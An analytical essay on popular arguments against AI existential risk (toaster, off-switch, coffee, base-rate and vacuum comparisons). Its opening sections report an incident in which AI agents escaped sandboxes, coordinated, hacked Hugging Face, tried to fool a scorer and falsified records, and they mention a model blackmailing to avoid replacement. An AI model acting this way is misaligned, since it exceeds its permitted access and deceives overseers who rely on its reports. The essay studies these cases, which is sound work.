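In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security problems when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the incident by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

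According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title as the report that the agents had quickly found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheat.

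Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* explains that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers and penalize cheating. No such check existed, and the cheated answers would have received full marks. Some agents ended their own runs to produce information for the others, and a minority refused to take part, calling the attack unethical and outside their task.

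The finding about motive is less certain than the fact of the break-in. There were far too many records for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried about the incident. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in the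 Argentine newspaper Perfil, observes that the two men made the same diagnosis, but LeCun concluded that there was nothing to fear and Bessent that the companies must answer for what happened.

LeCun is right that the agents had a task from OpenAI and showed no sign of hating anyone. But "exactly what they've been asked to do" describes only their goal, which was to solve test problems. OpenAI hadn't asked them to break into another company. Unlike a toaster, the agents chose that method themselves.

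Some weeks earlier, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi had blamed the agents' training as well as the sandboxes. He thinks an AI fails the test if it tries to attack what it should know is a real target, whether or not it succeeds. He also discusses tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies because a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but another realised this and kept going. LeCun could take this as support for his view, since it suggests that a system's design and training affect whether it behaves well. But it also suggests that developers don't yet reliably get systems to behave well.

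The toaster comparison fails on either reading. If the sandboxes were the problem, then AI agents need strong containment even when they are only doing their jobs, and toasters don't. If training was the problem, then a system can learn to pursue a task in ways its makers would forbid. Neither reading requires the agents to be alive, as Andreessen feared people would imagine. He can still say that nothing came to life, but it doesn't follow that nothing will go wrong.

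*The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defends a more careful version of the tool view. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and describes the agents as sophisticated instruments that broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. This definition is reasonable and rightly leaves people responsible. But an instrument in this sense can do almost everything Russell was worried about, since his coffee robot didn't originate its goal either. The article's author had also proposed that an agent shows real agency if it can refuse a task because of its own values. The minority of agents that refused are awkward for his view. He could answer that their values came from training, but most people also get their values from others, such as parents and schools.

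The incident is also mixed evidence about instrumental goals. To help with their task, the agents gained access to computers that nobody had given them, much as the thesis predicts. But some ended their own runs, which looks like the opposite of self-preservation. This fits LeCun's claim that machines have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. It also fits Russell's argument, because he expects a system to preserve itself only when that serves its goal, and here stopping served the goal better.

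Nobody has shown that such behaviour leads to extinction. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. Her judgement is striking because she had studied the records, but her figure is an impression, and agents that cheat on a test are still a long way from being able to defeat every attempt to stop them.

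### "Just unplug it"

Many people who aren't reassured by the toaster comparison are reassured by the thought that somebody can switch off an AI system if it misbehaves. Pinker gives the example of HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut named Dave disables with a screwdriver. But by then HAL has killed the other four people on board, having discovered that two of the crew were thinking of disconnecting it. A film isn't evidence about AI, but this one fits Russell's point better than Pinker's.

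Unplugging a system works if people notice that something is wrong, know which machines it is running on, still control those machines and are willing to do without it. This is easy with a toaster but can be hard even with a program that has no intelligence. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended. A friend sent instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the program had clogged the network. Administrators removed the program within days, but it couldn't respond to anything they did, as a capable AI system might.

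In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that a model was loose, according to *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. Social Europe, which begins the story with unauthorised communication in May, puts the delay at more than two months and says the discovery was largely an accident. Agents had also falsified some of the records of their own work, and an off switch is not much use to someone relying on false records. According to noze, 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined were falsified.

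There is also some evidence of AI systems trying to avoid replacement. Ma mentions cases of an AI trying to blackmail a person who threatened its task. In the best-known example, from 2025, Anthropic gave its model invented emails and deliberately left it few ways other than blackmail to avoid being replaced. The test shows that a model can behave like this, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

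Swoboda and colleagues identify a more general form of the unplugging argument as one of the three most popular arguments against AI existential risk. They call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its basic idea is that a catastrophe would take several steps, and people would have a chance to intervene at each of them:

1. An AI system could cause an existential catastrophe only by passing through several stages.
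2. At each stage people would have a good chance of noticing the danger and stopping it.
3. Therefore a catastrophe is very unlikely.

This is a much stronger argument than a remark about plugs, because it doesn't depend on any one measure working. Suppose there are five checkpoints and each has a 1 in 5 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

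or about 1 in 3,000. But now suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that the system is good at hiding what it is doing, and that this would defeat all five checkpoints at once. The chance of failure becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00032) ≈ 0.05,

or about 1 in 20, and adding a sixth checkpoint of the same kind would barely change it. These numbers are only illustrative. Like the arguments for the collider's safety, checkpoints add much protection only if one mistake can't defeat them all.

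People who expect checkpoints to fail together also have to assume a lot. In the scenario Swoboda and colleagues describe, people discover that the AI isn't doing what they intended and try to shut it down or change its goal. It resists and succeeds because by then it is far more intelligent than they are. Someone can accept that an AI would have a reason to resist and still doubt that it could ever win.

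AI's dependence on people and physical resources is one good reason for doubt. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that a superintelligent AI that designed a faster chip would still need factories, energy and materials from all over the world to make it. Pinker concludes that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". An AI would certainly be foolish to harm the people who run its power stations if it couldn't replace them. But it might get cooperation by paying for it or by deceiving people, and agents that can break into other companies' computers are no longer isolated from the world. Naam's point makes a sudden takeover much less plausible than a gradual one.

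Pinker and LeCun also suggest simply not building dangerous systems. "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it", LeCun said in 2023, as TechSpot reported. This is sensible advice if a company knows a system is unsafe before building it and no rival is willing to go ahead. Thezvi writes that OpenAI had received repeated warnings before July that its models were escaping their sandboxes, and that it ran the tests anyway.

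By October 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of claims that human-level AI is near, was using a tool comparison to argue for withdrawing AI agents that have open access to the internet. Responding to another incident at Anthropic in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) says companies should take them off the market until somebody can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes."

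A car with bad brakes is dangerous without wanting anything, so Marcus can agree with Andreessen that AI has no wants and still consider it dangerous. A car recall works because the carmaker can trace the owners and a regulator can order it to act. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw it at least as easily, if it is willing to lose the income. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody knows where all the copies are or can recall them.

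## Coffee and other false alarms

Some sceptics compare warnings about AI, rather than AI itself, with earlier warnings that came to nothing and now look foolish. One odd example is coffee, which once alarmed kings and sultans but worries few people today.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to make sense of this comparison in an essay that is also available as a recording, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He was answering a thread on Twitter, whose argument he sums up roughly like this:

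1. People once worried about coffee.
2. Coffee turned out to be safe.
3. Therefore AI will turn out to be safe.

People have made the same argument to him with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee. He usually replies that other worries came true, and asks how anyone knows that AI isn't more like those. To show how little the premises support the conclusion, he compares the argument to saying that somebody once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, so AI is also a kind of fish.

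### Alexander's attempts to repair the argument

Very intelligent people make the coffee argument, so Alexander looks for a better argument they might have in mind. One possibility is that most technologies don't go wrong. Another is that the world has never ended, so people who predict doom have a terrible record. Neither explains why anyone would bring up coffee. Alexander rejects the first because the same people also argue from overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The problem with the second is that people who feared overpopulation expected many deaths, not human extinction, and mass deaths do happen, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

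The coffee example may instead be meant to show only that a warning can be wrong. That refutes someone who is absolutely certain of an AI catastrophe, but few people are. Alexander compares this argument to telling someone who doubts he will win the lottery that another person once won.

The coffee example might also be meant to remind people of many other false alarms, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander responds with dangers that people worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He says anyone making this argument first has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts anyone could.

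This objection confuses how often warnings are right with how often dangers go unnoticed. Suppose that over a century people give 100 warnings, of which 5 are right, and miss 200 other dangers entirely. They have been too complacent 200 times and too alarmed 95 times, but any particular warning still has only a 5 per cent chance of being right. People have already raised the alarm about AI, so the share of warnings that are right matters more here than the number of dangers missed. Leaded petrol does belong among the correct warnings, because the physiologist Yandell Henderson and others warned about it in the 1920s.

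In his last attempt, Alexander treats coffee as one small piece of evidence among many. Someone who says that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks hasn't proved it, but good tanks are surely some evidence. He thinks the strength of that evidence depends on how the speaker found it. If a hundred things matter in a war, each side will be better at some of them, so a person looking for Russian advantages was bound to find one. Coffee has the same problem, because *Pessimists Archive*, whose podcast episode on coffee bans appears on HumanProgress, specialises in old fears about new things and would have plenty of material even if most warnings were right.

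Alexander concludes that he still doesn't know what these people are thinking. He also admits that he once liked Russell's story about Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which is the same argument in reverse.

The coffee comparison can also be read as a parity argument, though he doesn't try this reading. Suppose someone says that AI must be dangerous because powerful and famous people are afraid of it. Coffee is an excellent reply to that particular argument. Powerful and famous people were afraid of coffee too, so their fear alone isn't enough to show that something is dangerous.

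Coffee may not even have been a false alarm, if the rulers who opposed it feared political organising rather than the drink. Jessica Pearce Rotondi explains on History.com that Ottoman sultans banned coffee houses to stop dissidents from gathering. Murad IV also had a personal reason, since soldiers from a corps known to frequent the cafés had killed his brother and his uncle. In a footnote, Alexander says that people who organised in coffee houses contributed to the revolutions in England in 1688 and France in 1789. On 12 July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy, and the Bastille fell two days later.

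### What readers said in its defence

One of Astral Codex Ten's readers gave the argument the support it needs by using the whole record of such predictions instead of one anecdote. People have made dire predictions about almost every new technology, he wrote, such as that trains would kill everyone aboard above a certain speed, and nearly all were mostly or completely wrong. He concluded that before looking at the evidence, we should assume that AI almost certainly won't kill everyone. He added that this starting assumption is no excuse for ignoring the evidence.

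Another reader thought the argument was really about prediction. On this view, a disaster that nobody foresaw is further evidence that experts forecast badly, so Alexander's list of neglected dangers helps the sceptics. But bad forecasting doesn't justify confidence that AI will be harmless, because that is also a forecast.

A third reader suggested that people are applying a rule of thumb that threats usually don't materialise when the people describing them gain from being believed. The rule is sensible for dealing with salesmen but harder to apply to AI, because some of those giving the warnings are among the people who gain most from the technology. Another reader pointed out that outsiders raised the alarm about most earlier technologies while their builders were dismissive, and that with AI the pattern is closer to the reverse. A sceptic can answer, as Ng does, that companies also benefit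 from making their products sound powerful.

### Reference classes and base rates

The reader who mentioned trains was relying on a base rate, which is the share of past cases that turned out a certain way. A base rate always comes from a reference class, and someone has to choose which past cases belong in it. If 25 of 500 warnings about new technologies came true, the base rate is

25 ÷ 500 = 0.05,

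or 5 per cent, and that is a natural starting probability for the next such warning.

One warning belongs to many classes, which makes it difficult to choose one for comparison. When a computer scientist who helped develop AI says it might cause human extinction, he is predicting the end of the world, warning about his own invention and warning about a new technology. The examples below are real, but the counts are invented to show how much the choice of class matters.

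| Reference class | An alarm that came to nothing | A warning that came true | Invented record | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | The preacher William Miller's, for 1844 | None | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Warnings by a technology's own developers | A nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere | Careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria | 8 of 20 | 40% |
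| Warnings about new technologies in general | Fast trains would kill their passengers | Leaded petrol would poison people | 25 of 500 | 5% |

All three figures are correct for their class, but none is the probability of human extinction from AI. In the second row, "came true" means something serious happened, such as bacteria becoming resistant. A record of such harms may be a reason to listen to developers' warnings, but we can't use it to estimate how often those warnings are followed by extinction.

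The obvious remedy is to choose the class of cases most like the one being judged. Émile Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, rejects comparisons with most technologies because cars can't design better cars, while AI may be able to design better AI. As with other analogies, this difference matters only if it affects why past warnings failed. If they usually failed because the trouble developed slowly and people corrected it in time, then a rapidly self-improving AI, if one is possible, would be an exception. If they usually failed because the danger was imaginary, self-improvement makes no obvious difference.

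Narrow classes also contain few cases. Besides the warnings about penicillin and the atmosphere, physicists on the Manhattan Project warned in 1945 of a nuclear arms race, which happened. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other pioneers of genetic engineering asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, which turned out to be far safer than they had feared. Two of these four warnings came true. But even if developers were right only one time in five, a random four of their warnings would include at least two correct ones with probability

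1 − 0.8⁴ − (4 × 0.2 × 0.8³) ≈ 0.18,

so four cases can't distinguish a rate of 20 per cent from one of 50. These four weren't chosen at random either.

The narrowest class is earlier warnings about AI. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people often say such warnings have already failed but never name one. One possible example is from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. That counts against the warning, though the concern was fake text and spam rather than extinction.

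In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for false alarms, cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that was minor or didn't exist. They found 88 alleged cases and accepted only four as genuine. One was the swine flu of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A critic objected that they had counted highly uncertain risks as real even where nobody had demonstrated any harm.

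Even an undisputed count wouldn't show how often warnings are wrong, because Hansen and colleagues started from accusations of overreaction. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports are biased the other way. Most of their cases are warnings that people failed to act on, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Someone who reads only those reports may think warnings are nearly always right, the opposite of what someone who reads only about swine flu and coffee will think.

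### Shermer's zero per cent

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, published in Scientific American in 2017, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". His other reasons include that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of things to go wrong and that AI has developed slowly. He concludes that we have plenty of time to build in safeguards. Rohit Krishnan, in Freethink's *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, similarly suggests that fear of AI could be the latest in "a fine tradition of worrying about the end of the world".

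If an apocalypse means human extinction, the figure had to be zero. Wheatley (2024) makes this point about corporations in *People are wrong on the internet, AI edition*, noting that if they had killed us all, we wouldn't be here to discuss it. This is a selection effect, meaning that the way we get our evidence rules out some of what we might have seen. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same kind of bias in arguments from the Earth's survival.

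To see what it does to Shermer's statistic, imagine 1,000 civilisations, each of which receives one serious warning of extinction every century. Suppose these warnings are right one time in ten. After ten centuries the number of civilisations left is about

1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 349.

Each of the 349 surviving civilisations has had ten warnings, all false alarms, so a sceptic there can truthfully say that no warning has ever been right. The next warning still has a one in ten chance of being right. If every warning had been false, all 1,000 civilisations would have survived with the same record.

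Some philosophers would say that survival is still evidence. In John Leslie's example, a man faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that has survived has some reason to think the risks it faced were low, since low risks would have made its survival more likely. Philosophers still disagree about how similar the two cases are. Even on this view, surviving older dangers is weak evidence about a technology that didn't exist at the time.

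One partial way around the selection effect is to count near-misses, which people live to record. A reader of Astral Codex Ten half-remembered a lecture in which shipping had roughly one major disaster for every 100 near-misses. If that were right, a period with ten near-misses would have about a

10 ÷ 100 = 0.1

chance of a disaster, even if no ship had sunk. The reader doubted that the method would work for AI. Nobody knows how many incidents like the Hugging Face break-in to expect for each catastrophe, or whether one has anything to do with the other.

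If "apocalyptic" also covers lesser catastrophes, the number of correct predictions is not zero. In 1887 Friedrich Engels predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would kill one another, followed by famine, disease and the fall of monarchies. The First World War killed about nine million soldiers, and the German, Austrian and Russian emperors lost their thrones.

But the wider meaning gives the sceptic a better argument than Shermer's. People survive famines and epidemics and can check the forecasts afterwards, so the selection effect barely affects that part of the record, which contains many failed predictions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines that decade killed a few million. A sceptic can add that false alarms still have their ordinary causes, since frightening stories attract readers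 and the people who tell them may have a cure to sell.

Global cooling, another supposed false alarm, was mainly a story in the press. When Thomas Peterson and colleagues reviewed the scientific papers of 1965 to 1979, they found 7 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming. Other predictions don't come true because people act on the warnings, as with the ozone layer, which critics cite as a scare that came to nothing. The millennium bug is harder to judge. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so in 2000 many computers would have treated the year as 1900, and companies spent heavily to fix them. One reader had expected serious damage anyway, because by his estimate about half of small businesses had done nothing, and he still doesn't understand why there was so little. The repairs probably prevented real trouble, but if he is right about the small businesses, the warnings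 were also exaggerated.

### Cegłowski's visitors in robes

In a talk in Zagreb, published as *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine people in funny robes at the front door, who say that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour of conversation, their case seems irrefutable on the inside view, which judges arguments on their merits. The outside view considers who is making the arguments and in what setting, and from that view these people are obviously a cult.

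Cegłowski thinks fear of superintelligence looks bad from the outside too. He calls it "Religion 2.0", because its believers expect an all-powerful being, possible immortality and a coming day of reckoning, and urgently need money. He suspects that very clever people are especially prone to it and good at spreading it. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended his talk in June 2026.

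He borrows part of this from Alexander, who had described reading crackpot histories, finding each one completely convincing, and then being just as convinced by the rebuttals. A person like that learns not to trust a convincing argument, and probability theory supports him. Suppose he gives a strange claim a 1 per cent chance of being true. Clever advocates could make a convincing case for it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. After he hears a convincing case, his probability should be

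(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.015,

so it has risen only from 1 per cent to 1.5. Now suppose outsiders can test the main steps, and a false claim would survive the tests only 5 per cent of the time. With 0.05 in place of 0.6, the answer is about 15 per cent.

It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone can test the claims. In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was nearly true then, but it is less so now that researchers can test some of the feared steps in today's systems.

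The outside view also works only if the features it relies on are more common among false claims than true ones. Robes and a remote compound probably are. Urgency and requests for money don't help much, because anyone who had found a real danger would also be in a hurry and need funds. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, by Malcolm and Simone Collins, looks for more useful features by comparing accurate predictions of doom with inaccurate ones. This is a better method than listing failures because it uses both kinds of case. But one of its tests, whether the people raising a concern offer solutions that others can act on, is doubtful, since an asteroid heading for the Earth in 1900 would have been a real danger that nobody could have done anything about.

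Cegłowski also makes inside arguments, which dispute the case for AI risk on its merits, and MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers both kinds of argument point by point. One inside argument is that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so a superintelligent AI might not be able to talk people into things either. Intelligence doesn't guarantee persuasion, but people get most cats to the vet by other means, and an AI might not need persuasion either.

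### A place to start

Past false alarms can justify giving a new warning a low probability at first. How low depends on which past warnings it is compared with, but it shouldn't be zero, because no evidence could ever raise it from there. Someone who starts at 5 per cent because most warnings about technology turn out to be wrong has already taken the false alarms about trains and video games into account, and shouldn't lower the figure again when the one about coffee is mentioned.

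Evidence about the case itself should then move the figure. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if a warning is right as it would be if the warning were wrong. A person who started at 5 per cent should move to

(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34,

and one who started at 40 per cent should move to about 87. A result that pointed equally strongly the other way would take them down to about 0.5 and 6 per cent. They still disagree, but they now have a reason to look for more tests.

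Cegłowski opens his talk with people who did this. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they collide hard enough, and this releases energy:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV.

If enough of that energy went into making more nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread through the air. The physicists calculated that the fireball would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, and went ahead with the test. They did this calculation instead of arguing that no explosion had ever set off such a reaction.

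## Vacuum cleaners and everyday death rates

People who think a danger is exaggerated often compare it with an everyday way of dying. *Why we won't die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio on 16 September 2026, opens by saying that people are much more likely to die in an accident while vacuuming than to be murdered. Yet much of the discussion of AI, it says, is about a machine that gets out of control and kills everyone.

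The author uses the vacuum cleaner to make only a general point, that the things people fear most are often not the things most likely to kill them. The author doesn't conclude that AI is as safe as a vacuum cleaner, and calls it intellectually dishonest to put the risk of enormous damage at zero. The article dismisses a conscious AI that rebels against people as science fiction, but takes seriously both terrorists and hackers who use AI deliberately and systems that do great harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave them. The author thinks neither of these could wipe out humanity, and complains that they distract people from existing harms such as deepfakes, biased decisions and lost jobs. For the enormous but improbable dangers, the author recommends regulation similar to that for nuclear power.

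The statistic comes from a scale that the statistician Frank Duckworth devised. In the version that Brookston Beer Bulletin prints, certain death scores 8 and one game of Russian roulette, with its 1 in 6 chance, scores 7.2, so each whole point stands for a factor of ten. Readers easily miss this, according to World Wide Words, and think a 4 is nearly as bad as a 6. Dying while vacuuming scores 5.5 and murder, for a newborn boy, scores 4.6, which makes vacuuming

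10⁰·⁹ ≈ 8

times as dangerous. But a lifetime of car travel also scores 5.5, and it is hard to believe that vacuum cleaners kill as many people as cars do. Perhaps the entry counts everyone who dies while vacuuming, including those who have a heart attack. Duckworth himself stressed that his figures were only guidelines, as *The Quantification of Personal Risk*, a report of one of his lectures, records.

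The general point doesn't depend on this example. A reader makes a mistake only if they go on to compare how many people AI catastrophes and vacuuming each kill in a typical year.

### Two hazards with the same average

Imagine a country of 100 million people that faces two hazards. Hazard A gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year, independently of everybody else. This is also the yearly risk of murder that Calman and Royston (1997), in *Risk language and dialects*, give. Hazard B does nothing in most years, but every year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it kills the whole population. Each hazard kills an average of

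100,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000

people a year, and each person is in exactly as much danger from one as from the other.

The hazards differ in how far a single year's total strays from the average. Statisticians measure this with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a year's total and the average. For A it is

√(100,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.99999) ≈ 32,

and for B it is

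100,000,000 × √(0.00001 × 0.99999) ≈ 316,000.

Hazard A will kill between 900 and 1,100 people in almost every year, so anyone with a few years of records knows how dangerous it is. For B, the chance that fifty years pass without a single death is

0.99999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.9995,

or 99.95 per cent. Someone who averages fifty years of records will almost certainly get about 1,000 deaths a year for A, which is right, and zero for B.

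A clean record would look much the same if B were far more dangerous. Suppose its yearly chance is really 1 in 100, which means an average of a million deaths a year. Fifty years would still pass without a death with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

As a rule of thumb, *n* years without a catastrophe are strong evidence only against yearly chances above about 3 ÷ *n*. If the chance were higher, a catastrophe would have happened by then at least 95 per cent of the time. For fifty years, the threshold is about 6 per cent. To show from records alone that B is as rare as 1 in 100,000 a year, the country would need about 300,000 years of records without a catastrophe.

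Our species is roughly that old, and the Il Foglio article mentions its resilience as a reason to think AI couldn't drive it extinct. But surviving older dangers is weak evidence about a new technology, which is also the problem with Shermer's zero per cent.

Most real hazards fall somewhere between A and B. If a hazard kills an average of 1,000 people a year in separate groups of *k*, the standard deviation is about

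√(1,000 × *k*).

If plane crashes kill an average of 1,000 people a year, in independent crashes that each kill 100, the standard deviation is about 316 deaths. A bad year might then have nearly twice the usual number of deaths, but it won't have a thousand times as many. Because one crash doesn't cause another, it makes sense to compare death rates for flying and driving, even though the passengers on a plane die together.

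### Ladders, bedsheets and Ebola

In October 2014, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa, some people played down the danger to Americans by comparing it with corn syrup and vending machines. The Health Care Blog (2014) gives the example of arguing that there is no reason to ban flights because more Americans die each year from high-fructose corn syrup than from Ebola. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, called this kind of reasoning "the empiricism of the idiots", according to Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb*.

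His objection was that infections multiply. Ebola cases were doubling every twenty days, which makes about eighteen doublings in a year, and

2¹⁸ ≈ 260,000.

At that rate 10,000 cases would become more than two billion. An epidemic always slows long before then, but unlike vending machine accidents, infections cause more infections. Taleb wanted governments to act quickly in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, even if it looked like an overreaction, because an outbreak is easiest to stop near its source.

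Taleb (2020), in *The Technical Incerto Collection*, sets out the argument more formally, using falls from ladders and people who get tangled in their bedsheets. Deaths of this kind are thin-tailed, meaning that the chance of a total far above the average shrinks extremely fast. For Hazard A, a standard formula called the Chernoff bound puts the chance of 2,000 or more deaths in a year at no more than

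(e ÷ 4)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

Deaths from epidemics are fat-tailed. Very large death tolls are rare, but far less rare than in a thin-tailed process such as accidental deaths involving bedsheets, and a single one can exceed the total from all ordinary years combined. Taleb's rule is never to compare a fat-tailed process with a thin-tailed one. To show why, he asks readers to imagine a newspaper report that two billion people have suddenly died, for which Ebola is a far more likely cause than bedsheets.

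He makes the same complaint about epidemiologists who, he says, compared the risk of dying from Covid-19 with that of drowning in a swimming pool. He grants that the two risks might at first have been similar for any one person. But you are more likely to catch Covid if your neighbour has it, whereas your neighbour's drowning doesn't raise your risk of drowning.

Taleb is right that past deaths are a poor guide to how bad an epidemic can get. But it doesn't follow that we worry too much about diabetes and too little about Ebola, as he also says. Diabetes kills more than a million people every year, and a government might save more lives by treating it. That depends on how likely a vast epidemic is. The newspaper report doesn't show how likely that is, because Ebola would be a better explanation than bedsheets even if the chance of two billion deaths were one in a trillion.

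*Risking it all* (Bar-Yam, 2014) applied similar reasoning to Ebola in the United States, where health officials opposed quarantine for medical workers returning from West Africa. No major American outbreak followed, but this is only weak evidence that the officials were right, because even if there had been a small chance of a large outbreak, it probably would not have happened.

### The coronavirus and the flu

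The best-known recent comparison of this kind was between influenza and COVID-19. KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* appeared on 24 January 2020, when the new coronavirus had killed 26 people. Influenza had killed 6,600 Americans that winter and could kill up to 61,000 in a bad year. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, said the coronavirus would be "a blip on the horizon in comparison. The risk is trivial."

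Similar statements followed. On 29 January, when 106 people had died, all in China, Axios (2020) called the virus a serious threat but told readers who feared it and hadn't had a flu shot that they had it backwards. On 3 February, *For Americans, flu remains a bigger threat than coronavirus* (Karlamangla, 2020) reported about 10,000 American flu deaths since October and none from the coronavirus. The next day, Advisory Board (2020) repeated Schaffner's view that the coronavirus made people anxious because it was new, mysterious and from an exotic place.

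The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. By the end of the year Covid-19 had killed about 350,000 Americans, nearly six times as many as flu kills in a bad year.

The figures in these reports were accurate when they appeared, and getting a flu shot was good advice. But the reporters were comparing most of a flu season with the first few weeks of an outbreak that was still growing. Flu is contagious too, so they had not compared linked harms with independent ones. However, many people have some immunity to flu, there is a vaccine, and decades of records show how bad a season usually gets, whereas no such records existed for the coronavirus.

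The KFF article contained enough information to show the problem. It said that nobody had antibodies to the virus, that British researchers put the number of infections at 4,000, and that each patient seemed to be infecting about two others. If that continued for twelve rounds, the last round alone would infect

4,000 × 2¹² ≈ 16 million

people, more than the 13 million Americans who had caught flu that winter. With about a week between rounds, this would take three months. The article also said that nobody yet knew how easily the virus spread, which was a good reason not to call the risk trivial.

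In Schaffner's defence, it had been right to say that flu was the bigger threat to Americans during several earlier outbreaks. SARS infected eight Americans in the early 2000s and killed none of them. Two patients in the United States had MERS, and both survived. Ebola never spread widely there. But Covid-19 killed roughly as many Americans in 2020 as flu kills in ten years.

### Advice for plant managers

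Risk communication researchers have long been wary of such comparisons. In the 1980s new American laws required chemical companies to tell their neighbours more about what their plants released, and the industry's trade association commissioned a manual to help plant managers do so, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988). The association mainly wanted tables of risk figures, and Peter Sandman later wrote that he and his co-authors produced the rest of the manual to soften them.

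The manual's chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks by how well the authors expected the public to receive them.

| Rank | What the manager compares the risk with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, an official standard, or another estimate | The risk is 40 per cent lower than before the plant installed scrubbers |
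| 2 | The risk of doing nothing, of an alternative, or of the same thing elsewhere | Burning the waste or burying it |
| 3 | A peak in the same risk, or all sources of the same harm | An average day and the day a valve failed |
| 4 | Costs, benefits, workers' exposure, or other causes of the same disease | Lung cancer from the emissions and from radon |
| 5 | An unrelated risk | The emissions and the drive to the meeting |

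Comparisons with unrelated risks rank last because they have little relevance and tend to ignore what people care about besides the size of a risk. The manual's list of these concerns starts with catastrophic potential, followed by dread, whether people chose the risk, and how new, familiar and controllable it is. A manager who tells a public meeting that the emissions are less dangerous than driving to the meeting seems to be arguing that the audience must accept them, and that anyone who drives has given up the right to object. The manual calls this a false argument. People drive because it is useful to them, but nobody asked whether they wanted the emissions. A comparison between AI and vacuuming would also belong in the fifth rank, because people choose to vacuum, and vacuum cleaners are familiar and can't cause a catastrophe.

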